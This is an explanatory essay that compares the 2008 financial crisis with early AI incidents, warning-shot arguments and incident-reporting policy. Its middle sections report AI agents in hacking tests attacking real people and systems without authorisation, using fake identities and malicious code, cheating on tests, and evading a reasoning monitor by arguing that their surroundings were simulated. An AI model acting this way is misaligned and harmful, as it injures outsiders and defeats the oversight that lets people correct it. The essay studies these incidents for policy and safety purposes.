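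In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. In a third, he asked students to guess the answers of others who had not known the outcome, and the error was 8.7 points. Critics of the Federal Reserve face much the same task as this last group, because they must work out how things looked to people who did not know the outcome.

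Attempts to replicate the research have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of replications, lists a successful replication of the second experiment, done with 890 people in 2021, and two failed replications, in 2024 and 2025. But *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that psychologists have found the bias in many other experiments and real settings. It adds that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might.

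Fischhoff found that telling students an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds they gave it. A reader today could make a rough correction for this by halving their own odds for the crisis.

| Chance of a crisis that seems right today | Chance after halving the odds |
|---|---|
| 15% | 8% |
| 30% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 67% |

With the invented costs used earlier, public capital was worth providing if the chance of a crisis was above 20 percent. Someone who now thinks the chance was 30 percent in the spring of 2008 should therefore be less sure that officials were wrong to wait, but someone who thinks it was 50 percent can still criticise them. The correction is crude, because students reading a short passage are not much like people who have studied a crisis for years.

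Documents from the time protect better against hindsight. Lehman failed stress tests in May and June 2008, and its later bankruptcy does not make those results more alarming. Hindsight can still affect which documents people choose to quote.

### Was it reasonable to wait?

In the autumn of 2007, officials had good reason to wait before putting public money into banks. The chance of a collapse seemed low, banks were about to report their losses, and rate cuts and short-term loans were available and easy to reverse.

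Waiting is harder to defend after the rescue of Bear Stearns. Waiting is useful because people can learn more in the meantime, but supervisors inside Lehman did not check what its property was worth. Preparation also took so little effort that even very low odds of a crisis justified it. Reasonable caution can therefore explain the lack of a general rescue in April 2008, but not why the Treasury still had no workable way to buy mortgage securities in September.

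Reasonable waiting is hard to distinguish from misreading the danger, because in both cases an official acts as if the chance of disaster is low. Bernanke could have applied his own rule perfectly and still waited too long if he underestimated that chance.

Uncertainty about whether banks lacked cash or capital was a weaker reason to wait, because new capital would have helped in either case. A government that bought shares in a sound bank could sell them later, so its mistake would have been easier to reverse than a firm's mistake of building a factory it didn't need. The expectation of future rescues would have been harder to undo.

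Moral hazard is a more plausible reason for refusing to help one firm than for refusing to help all of them. By August 2007 banks had already bought the bad securities, so a refusal could discourage only future risk-taking. Farhi and Tirole's model also suggests that a threat to let most of the system fail is not believable. Officials may have thought that Lehman was a single firm that could fail safely, without realising how many others its failure would endanger.

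The fear of asking Congress for money and being refused fits the theory of runs well, because a public request would also alert people to the danger.

Nobody could measure the chance of a collapse within the next few months, partly because it depended on what lenders expected other lenders to do. Officials also could not reliably estimate how much damage a rescue would prevent, or how much extra risk it would lead banks to take. In the April 2008 example, the right decision changes when the chance of a collapse passes 8 percent, but no evidence at the time could reliably distinguish 5 percent from 10.

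Banks' need for capital was easier to estimate, as the stress tests of May 2009 showed, but supervisors did not estimate it for the large banks as a group before Lehman failed.

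## What has followed early AI incidents so far

Officials in 2008 could check interest rates and credit default swap premiums every day. People who want to treat early AI incidents as warnings have much poorer data. An AI incident occurs when an AI system causes harm, nearly does, or behaves in a dangerous way its makers did not intend. Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from news articles and AI developers' own reports.

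### What the databases count

The AI Incident Database, which relies on public contributions, listed 1,200 incidents in October 2025. The OECD runs a larger monitor that gathers incidents from news around the world. Neither count can show by itself whether AI is becoming more dangerous. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that the number of recorded incidents depends on how risky each use of a system is, how much people use it, and how many incidents get reported. If the risk of each use halves, use grows fourfold, and the share of incidents that journalists report doubles, the database will show four times as many incidents even though the system has become safer.

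Public health agencies face a similar problem when testing for a disease is patchy, so they often describe an outbreak by its phase. Abraham and colleagues propose six phases for each type of AI incident: no evidence that it happens, rare, expanding rapidly, common and uncontrolled, common but controlled, and rare and controlled.

The researchers tested whether a database could identify the right phase by looking at self-driving cars, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days. The AI Incident Database held 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. The researchers assigned each month since January 2019 to a phase twice, once from the database and once from the official reports. The two assignments matched in 15.3 percent of months, compared with 9.7 percent expected by chance. The database never recorded more than four incidents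 in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. Some of the mismatch may arise because the database also includes crashes of Teslas under human supervision and a few incidents outside California. But crashes of self-driving cars attract a lot of press, so databases probably do worse on less newsworthy harms.

The researchers also studied 296 incidents involving deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. They adjusted for public interest and for the availability of deepfake software, which they estimated from the popularity of eight programs on a code-sharing site. After these adjustments, incidents appeared to rise permanently in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. But the researchers had data up to 2025, and an official in March 2022 could not have known that the rise would last.

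A warning is also more useful when somebody can act on it. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, Uber suspended its self-driving operations and regulators in several states investigated. Nobody could halt the use of deepfake software in the same way, because anonymous users had already copied it thousands of times. The researchers' measure of deepfake risk fell after TikTok changed its rules in August 2020, but not after the international declarations and laws of 2022 to 2024.

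*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) examined responses to AI incidents in three databases with 9,705 entries in total. The researchers used a language model to identify what people had done after each incident, based on one news article per entry. The model found no response, or no AI incident, in 2,803 articles. The table shows how common some types of response were in the 6,893 entries the researchers could classify. The ranges cover the three databases, and an entry can include several types.

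| Reported response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Action by courts, police, regulators or lawmakers | 34–45% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30–43% |
| Restricting or withdrawing the system | 20–25% |
| Compensation, or limits on sales | 13–16% |
| Denial or refusal to act | 3–4% |

These figures probably overstate the response. The press reports lawsuits and fines more readily than silence, so the 3 to 4 percent for denial is almost certainly too low. An article may also report a promise that the company never kept. But companies make many engineering fixes without announcing them, and the researchers used only the first article linked to each incident, which may have appeared before an investigation or lawsuit began. They did not try to measure whether any response prevented further harm, and individual cases offer better evidence of that.

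### An espionage campaign

In November 2025 the American AI company Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, for espionage. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, describe the hackers as a state-sponsored group linked to China that targeted critical infrastructure in several countries. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, did most of the work.

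Anthropic itself found and disrupted the campaign. It was well placed to do so because it runs the model the hackers were using, and would not have been if they had downloaded a model and run it on their own computers. Anthropic attributed the incident to deliberate misuse by people. It also argued that the abilities the hackers exploited made its models crucial for defending against such attacks. The incident could therefore be a reason either to restrict these models or to use them more.

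### A test that reached real people

In the incidents that came to light in the summer of 2026, by contrast, nobody had asked the models to attack outsiders. The best documented one occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran a hacking exercise for agents on a simulated network 122 times, using seven models. They left internet access on so the agents could download tools, and turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full abilities.

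In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

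The behaviour began on 25 July, but nobody was watching the exercise as it ran. AISI noticed only on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged traffic through a network that hides where data comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour and published a report a week later.

AISI acted quickly once it recognised the danger, but it was slow to recognise that open internet access was no longer safe. It had accepted the risk with earlier models and admitted that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". There had been at least one sign a week before the alert. On 21 July, UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reported that the institute had found cheating in all its tests of models' hacking abilities. Cheating on a test is much less serious than attacking a stranger, but both involve a model ignoring the intended limits of its task.

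AISI first attributed the behavior to the agents' persistence, the difficulty of the task, and the lack of any instruction not to target outsiders. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible to solve within its limits. But agents sometimes behaved the same way even when they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

The institute responded by tightening its control of internet access, adding monitoring that can block an agent during a test, and checking that exercises are solvable. By early August it had scanned about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. As a government body changing its own practice, it needed no new law. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that this and similar disclosures had rattled policymakers and raised questions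 about who was liable and what developers should have to disclose.

In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) described AISI's simulated recreation of the exercise in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026*. Mythos 5 often wrote that the people it was targeting were part of the test, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers. They recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault, even when a model writes that it thinks everything is simulated.

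Newer Claude models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement may come from better training, or the newer models may be better at noticing when someone is testing them. In the second case, good results in a simulation would be weaker evidence of what they would do elsewhere. However, on 28 September, eight weeks after its first report, AISI said that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

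### How Anthropic's explanation changed

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three similar incidents from its own testing, in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation.

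Six weeks later Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had shown two faults of their own. They interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Historians of the 2008 crisis have the same difficulty inferring what officials believed from their reassuring speeches. In both cases, actions are better evidence of belief.

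The most serious case involved Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious program to a public library from which programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Researchers later tested whether the model had really mistaken the internet for a simulation by restarting it from points partway through the incident and changing the evidence it was given. With stronger signs that the systems were real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked about as much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

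The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the attack was allowed because the company shared a name with the fictional target in the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, though in most reruns it carried on. A single explanation or fix is therefore unlikely to cover all the incidents.

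Anthropic's first search also missed a case. In August, while gathering records for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, Anthropic staff found a fourth break-in that had gone unnoticed since January 2026. The company then searched about 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other cases as severe. It has given METR broad access to records and staff for an independent investigation.

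The incidents led Anthropic to change how it tests and monitors its models. It added a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within its stated limits, and set security requirements for outside testing firms. It also simulated the Mythos 5 incident. In the simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time, which is a large improvement but still a high failure rate. Anthropic did not find a single root cause in its training.

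One of the company's new safeguards, a monitor that looks for dangerous intentions in a model's written reasoning, also failed when the company tried it on the old incidents. It missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model had written a persuasive argument that its surroundings were simulated. Another monitor, which can block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

OpenAI also had a serious incident that summer, involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Anthropic copied parts of that attack into its tests, so at least one developer changed its testing because of another's accident. AISI published its findings partly so that others could learn from them. Such learning depends on disclosure, and a developer that does not search its records will have nothing to disclose. Anthropic's models appear in most of the cases described here, perhaps partly because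 Anthropic searched widely and published what it found.

### When the US government moved quickly

The fastest government action of 2026 came before any of these testing incidents became public. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models were available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

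The dates make it unlikely that the July disclosures influenced the order. Export controls restrict who can obtain a technology, and the request to OpenAI concerned a model that had not yet been widely released. Both suggest that officials feared what malicious users could do with the models. They could also have had the 2025 espionage campaign in mind, since it had shown that foreign hackers could use such models. This is an inference from the timing and the choice of law, and it does not rule out a private warning about a specific incident.

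In an earlier case with a much clearer trigger, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI in 2023 to temporarily stop processing Italians' data after a breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment information. According to Popchanovska and colleagues, OpenAI blocked the service in Italy, fixed several of the problems, and restored access that spring. The authority already had the legal power to act and a company it could order to comply, whereas US officials in 2008 could not put public capital into banks until Congress voted for it.

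### Which incidents should raise an alarm

Governments have started writing rules on which incidents developers must report, but Gomez and colleagues argue that the thresholds are often met too late. Under the European Union's AI Act, an event generally has to have caused harm before it counts as a serious incident. California's SB 53 uses thresholds such as more than 50 people killed or badly hurt, or more than $1 billion in property losses. Even the theft of a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it, counts only if death, injury or property damage follows. One exception is that developers must report a model that deceives them to get around controls, even without proof of harm.

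Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. They first ask whether AI was a cause and whether the incident falls within the rules' scope. If both are true, three kinds of event go straight to the highest level of response, even if nobody has been hurt: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; theft of model weights; and a developer's loss of control over a model. The World Health Organization similarly requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

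Other incidents get the highest response if their harm is at least "severe", the fourth of five levels, and containing them requires countries to work together. Assessors can group incidents that share a cause and judge their combined harm. Another criterion is whether the damage can be undone. A near miss that reveals a wider weakness leads to an alert, which means sharing information or offering help.

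The researchers tried the criteria on ten incidents.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored espionage with Claude Code | Escalate |
| Mass production of sexual deepfakes with the chatbot Grok | Escalate |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate |
| Russian influence campaigns | Escalate |
| Propaganda planted in AI training data | Escalate |
| Exposed database of a platform for AI agents | Alert |
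| An agent's public attack on a software maintainer | Alert |
| Alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard |
| Military targeting with AI | Discard |
| Failure to report a user's violent conversations | Discard |

At its peak, Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Each image might rank only at the second or third level of harm, but grouped together they were serious enough to escalate. The assessors still had to use judgement, because neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached the fourth level in any single category of the severity scale.

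The last discarded case shows a gap in the criteria. OpenAI's systems had reportedly flagged a user's violent conversations, but the company allegedly did not alert the authorities, and the user later carried out a school shooting. The framework's first rule excludes the case because AI did not cause the attack, even though the framework is meant to catch missed warnings and this one was especially serious.

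The July incident at AISI was not among the ten. Since it caused no known harm, it would probably have fallen below the main thresholds in the European and Californian laws. It would qualify for at least an alert under the proposed criteria, as a near miss. Whether it should go straight to the highest response depends on what counts as losing control. The model targeted strangers without permission, but staff could still shut it down within an hour of noticing.

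Waiting for an incident does not work well for harms that have no clear start or end. OpenAI reported in 2025 that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed signs of possible psychosis or mania, though such signs do not prove that the chatbot caused the problem. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for an unusual rise, as banks do with fraud losses, since an alarm set off by any number above zero would never stop. Developers would first have to agree on what to measure and publish it regularly, and those with the best data have the least incentive to report it.

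The ten-incident test shows how the criteria work, but not how well they warn of disasters. The researchers themselves chose the incidents, all of them already prominent, and judged the results. A reporting system would also have to deal with thousands of minor failures, and the test doesn't show what share of those would set off false alarms. It also can't measure what share of disasters the criteria would catch, because no large AI disaster has followed any of these incidents. The earlier calculation about financial alarms relied on both of those rates and on how often crises begin, and nobody has a reliable estimate of any of the three for AI disasters.

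## Arguments about AI warning shots, tested against 2007 and 2008

People who work on AI policy have to guess how governments will react to a "warning shot", an event that falls short of catastrophe but could prompt action against a larger danger of the same kind. Some expect a limited disaster to bring strict rules, while others think people will misread or forget most incidents. Some think governments will act before any disaster, and some think that even a frightening one would not slow a race between rivals.

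### Disasters that might bring action

The essay *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* relies mainly on Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979. Very little radiation escaped, and nobody has conclusively traced a death to the accident. But about 140,000 people left their homes, utilities cancelled many planned reactors, and American regulators approved no new ones until 2012. The essay contrasts this with COVID-19, which killed millions and led to few precautions against the next pandemic. It argues that people see a pandemic as a natural event but would blame an AI disaster on a company. Politicians, it predicts, would then compete to punish that company.

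The events of 2008 partly support this view. The US government went thirteen months without a general rescue, then adopted one within three weeks of Lehman's bankruptcy, but by then the panic had spread around the world. One reader of the essay objected that anti-nuclear pressure had led to strict rules for power stations but had done little to limit nuclear weapons. A government could likewise restrict commercial AI and keep building its own.

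### Why most incidents might fail as warnings

Sceptics argue that a warning shot must meet eight conditions at once. It has to be likely, and to happen early enough for people to prevent something worse. It has to be vivid, sudden and surprising enough to change minds. People must blame AI for it and turn against further AI development, instead of demanding more AI for defence. Someone must also have a workable response ready.

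Many plausible disasters would not meet all of these conditions. An AI-assisted pandemic would be vivid, but scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and showing that a virus's maker had used a chatbot would be harder still. Governments would also want AI to help design the vaccine. Some cyberattacks get much more attention than others. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside cybersecurity remember it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, did no physical damage but caused shortages and panic buying.

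If a possible disaster had an 80 percent chance of meeting each of the eight conditions, given that it had met the ones before, it would have only a 17 percent chance of meeting them all. But with ten such possible disasters, the chance that at least one would meet all eight is about 84 percent, if they are independent. They may not be, because people get used to repeated incidents.

In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, imagines an AI that controls hospital equipment and kills several thousand intensive care patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest. Elmore argues that an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean and what to do next.

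People may also learn the wrong lesson. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a halt to advanced AI development, argues that an AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy first attempt. The disasters people survive would therefore come from weaker systems. If a terrorist tricked a chatbot into helping to make a weapon, its developer could say that a smarter model would have seen through the trick. A shock can also start a race. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* gives the example of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in 1957, which frightened Americans into a space race after they had paid little attention to earlier Soviet weapons tests.

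The freeze of August 2007 met several of the eight conditions. It was sudden, surprising and widely linked to subprime mortgages. It failed as a warning largely because officials took it for a shortage of cash and had no larger response ready.

### Acting before a disaster

Others argue that AI differs from the dangers that politicians have ignored until people died. Politicians could usually expect to survive those disasters, but advanced AI might kill them too. Once they understand this, they should treat AI as seriously as a possible war. The best precedent is nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had seen an explosion. After the Second World War, both the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted to abolish these weapons.

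This precedent is weaker than it looks because governments raced to build an atomic bomb when they first grasped what one could do, and the serious proposals for international control came after Hiroshima. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a brief period after the war when radical controls seemed possible, though most of the proposals failed.

Public opinion could push leaders to act sooner. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (June 2026) found that 86 percent of 1,007 likely American voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. However, the institute campaigns on this issue, and in 2008 support for the bank rescue varied greatly with the wording of the question. Fear of extinction may also be a poor way to mobilise the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction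 was the least effective theme, while risks to jobs and children were the most effective.

In 2008, people failed to see the danger even when they had a lot to lose. Banks kept large amounts of the same kinds of mortgage securities they sold, and Lehman's managers held out for better offers until the firm collapsed.

### Why a disaster might not slow a race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any mental task a person can. Let V be the value of a safe AGI, π the chance that it is safe, D the loss to each side if it is not, and I the cost of deploying it. If the winner takes the whole prize, the expected payoffs are:

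leader = πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = −(1 − π)D

The follower suffers the same disaster as the leader, so (1 − π)D cancels when either side compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large the disaster would be. The table shows this for V = 100, I = 10 and an 80 percent chance of safety.

| | A disaster costs each side 100 | A disaster costs each side 1,000 |
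|---|---|---|
| Leader's expected payoff | 50 | −130 |
| Follower's expected payoff | −20 | −200 |
| Advantage of leading | 70 | 70 |

When D, the harm from a disaster, is 1,000, the leader expects to lose 130 but deploys anyway because following would be worse. A warning shot that convinced both sides that D was 1,000 instead of 100 would not change the advantage of leading. It could even speed up the race if each side trusted its own AGI more than its rival's. If each side thinks its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent, the same change in D raises the advantage of leading from 80 to 170.

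The algebra is right, but the conclusion depends on each side expecting the other to deploy if it holds back. Suppose both would get zero if neither deployed. When D is 100, a country would deploy even if it trusted its rival to wait, because it would expect to gain 50. When D is 1,000, a country with the same trust should wait, because zero is better than −130. Waiting becomes the better choice once D passes 350. A warning shot could therefore turn a race that neither side wants to leave into one that both would leave if they trusted each other.

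Tan reports a similar result from Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, in which cooperation can last if the harm from an unsafe AGI is greater than the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, when the rival has not yet accelerated. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also finds conditions in which both countries would prefer to pause but need to coordinate. Root (2026) suggests in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that accumulating risks could encourage cooperation too.

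The case for going first depends on two other assumptions. The cancellation requires the chance of safety to be the same whoever deploys. If holding back gave the rival time to raise that chance from 80 to 90 percent, the follower's expected loss would fall from 200 to 100, and following would be better than leading. In the model, the winner also gets nearly everything, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. If the two sides shared the prize equally, neither would gain by going first.

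Tan accepts that a warning shot could work if it led governments to change the payoffs. Governments could agree to share the profits, or require developers to put up a large deposit and forfeit it if they deploy an AGI without a safety certificate. In the example, being certain to lose a deposit of 70 would cancel the advantage of leading. But somebody must be able to collect the deposit, which would be difficult if the developer were a government.

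Banks that refused to raise capital in 2008 unless other banks did too faced a similar problem. The Treasury got around it in October by pressing nine large banks to accept public capital together, but no authority has comparable influence over rival countries.

### When past shocks produced agreements

| Shock | International result | What helped or hindered |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No treaty | The harm stayed in one country |
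| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | The Montreal Protocol in 1987 | Diplomats had a framework ready, and industry had substitutes |
| Chernobyl nuclear disaster, 1986 | Two binding conventions within five months | The International Atomic Energy Agency already had Soviet and Western members |
| WannaCry cyberattack, 2017 | Very little | No international body had authority to respond |
| COVID-19, from 2019 | A 2025 agreement without direct enforcement | Governments blamed one another, and the World Health Organization was weak |

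*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) cites the Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as proof that swift action is sometimes possible. But chemists had described the danger in 1974, so the action was swift only if measured from 1985. The paper also says that AI lacks even the scientific consensus that exists on climate change.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a study by the London research institute Chatham House, compares the financial crisis with the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19. It argues that the response to the financial crisis worked because four conditions held: the crisis hit all the major economies, the necessary institutions existed, people understood the cause, and a few officials had the authority to act quickly.

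This describes the autumn of 2008 better than the year before it. The Federal Reserve and the Treasury existed in August 2007 too, but officials could not agree on whether banks lacked cash or capital. Emergency powers also did not remove every political obstacle, since the House of Representatives voted down the first rescue bill. So strong institutions may be necessary for a quick response but do not guarantee one. Chatham House itself warns that crises often produce new rules, but not reliably good ones.

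### Four lessons from the crisis

People who draw lessons from 2008 warn against judging an event by the direct harm it does. Investors lost less than 2 percent on the funds that BNP Paribas froze, but the freeze revealed that nobody could value a whole class of securities that banks had borrowed against. This lesson applies well to AI near misses, such as the July 2026 incident in which a model attacked strangers without causing any known harm. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that international aviation rules already require investigations of near misses, without assigning blame. But almost every incident reveals some weakness, including scares that pass, such as the near-collapse of Long-Term Capital Management in 1998. It is therefore more useful to ask how many other systems share the fault and what would happen if they all failed together.

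The remedy people choose depends on whether they blame a local fault or a general cause. After Northern Rock, British officials looked for banks with the same fault, so they worried about HBOS sooner than about Royal Bank of Scotland. Anthropic first attributed its 2026 hacking incidents to a faulty set-up, which meant that it needed better test networks. It later attributed them to faults in the models themselves, which meant changing how it trained them.

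Officials do not always need the right diagnosis, though. New capital would have helped banks whether they were short of cash or insolvent. Tighter limits on what an AI agent can access would likewise help whether a network or the model was at fault.

*If Anyone Builds It* argues that AI developers cannot learn from accidents as NASA did after a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967. Engineers who understood every part of the spacecraft traced that fire to probable causes, including damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe. AI developers do not understand their models in that much detail. But they can restart a model partway through an incident, change one piece of evidence, and see what it does, as Anthropic did, whereas nobody could rerun August 2007 with different information.

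The rescue of Bear Stearns suggests that a successful fix can reduce the pressure to prepare. In the calm that followed, the Federal Reserve barely began to study what the failure of another investment bank would do. An AI developer that fixes the behaviour seen in one incident could become complacent in the same way. But the rescue also prompted some preparation, such as sending supervisors into the remaining investment banks. Without the rescue, the panic might have come in March. So officials should use the time a fix gives them, for example by setting a deadline to find out whether other firms have the same weakness.

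Many people also conclude that plans and legal powers must exist before a crisis, and preparation did make action faster in 2008. The Treasury could guarantee money market funds within days of Lehman's failure because it already controlled an emergency fund, whereas it still had no workable way to buy mortgage securities. But someone still has to decide to act, and officials had other powers and an emergency plan that they did not use before Lehman failed.

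### Where the comparison fails

AI risk has no equivalent of the Libor-OIS spread. AI companies' share prices mostly reflect expected profits, and a trader who bet on a disaster that destroyed the financial system could not collect the winnings. Much of the evidence about dangerous behaviour comes from developers' own tests. Banks' own tests were unreliable too, and in June 2008 Lehman passed its own but failed the Federal Reserve's. But supervisors had staff inside Lehman by then, and nobody has that kind of continuous access to every leading AI developer.

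Harm from AI may also be harder to reverse. Governments could still put capital into banks in October 2008, after the panic had started, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have copied it. Waiting is therefore riskier than it was in 2008. Officials then also had a better idea of what to do, because public capital and guarantees had ended earlier banking crises. There is no proven remedy for an AI system that escapes human control.

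Officials may find it easier, in one respect, to speak openly about AI than about banks. A public warning about a bank can start a run that brings it down. A warning about a model does not make the model more dangerous, although details of a security flaw can help attackers, and news of a rival's progress can speed up a race.

The largest problem is that people study the 2008 crisis because it ended badly. Suppose officials receive 100 equally strong warnings, and disaster follows five of them. Someone who studies only one of those five will conclude that the warning deserved action, and will learn nothing about the other 95. The evidence also includes scares that passed, such as those of 1987 and 1998, and disasters that precautions prevented, which are the hardest to count.

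### The risk of overreacting

Three Mile Island is also a warning against overreaction. The accident did little physical harm, but the new rules that followed made reactors much more expensive as well as safer. Where utilities burned coal instead, the added air pollution killed people. Strict limits on AI could delay medical treatments or ban work that would have made AI safer. A frightened government can also act against the wrong target. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States invaded Iraq, which had not carried them out.

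*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the US government after the imagined invention of AGI. Participants who thought the first country to develop AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those procedures slow officials down, but they also give people a chance to notice mistakes.

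These objections are strongest against measures that are expensive or hard to undo, such as a long ban or permanent emergency powers. They are much weaker against investigating an incident, writing a plan or temporarily restricting one model, because taking these steps over a false alarm would do little harm.

### Plans agreed in advance for AI

Chatham House recommends drafting international agreements before a crisis, fixing the main obligations but letting governments adapt other parts to the event. American officials did this for hydrofluorocarbons, greenhouse gases used in cooling, years before countries agreed in 2016 to phase them down. Chatham House also wants governments to define what would trigger emergency powers, such as the power to demand data from a developer or temporarily restrict a system. Courts would limit these powers to prevent misuse. Developers would build in circuit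 breakers, which block particular dangerous outputs, and kill switches, which shut a system down. Officials and companies would rehearse with simulated crises, and rival governments would keep private lines of communication open.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers have planned mostly for their own decisions. Their safety policies set out when a model's abilities require stronger protection, but cover much less of what cloud companies, power suppliers, governments and other developers would do if that protection failed. These organisations might therefore not seriously discuss a response with each other until a crisis. Mengesha cites experiments in which players paid into a common fund to avoid a shared disaster. When players did not know how much was needed, many stopped contributing because they doubted that others would pay enough.

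To close this gap, Mengesha proposes a public register of "if-then" plans. An independent panel would choose scenarios, and each organisation would file the threshold at which it would act, what it would do, and what resources it would set aside. For example, a developer might promise that if one of its agents attacked an outsider, it would cut the model's internet access within an hour and tell its cloud provider and the government within a day. The register's operator would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Some details could stay confidential. Organisations might also put up money that they would lose if they failed to act.

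A few willing organisations could start before countries agree on a treaty. Mengesha admits that some might file impressive plans they could not carry out, or lobby for easy scenarios. Badly set thresholds would also do harm, either by causing so many false alarms that people stop trusting the system or by raising too few alarms and letting damage build up.

The 2008 stress tests show how such a system can fail. Officials made the test easier, Lehman failed it anyway, and no agency appears to have required the firm to act. A register for AI would therefore need to give someone outside the company the power to enforce its plans.
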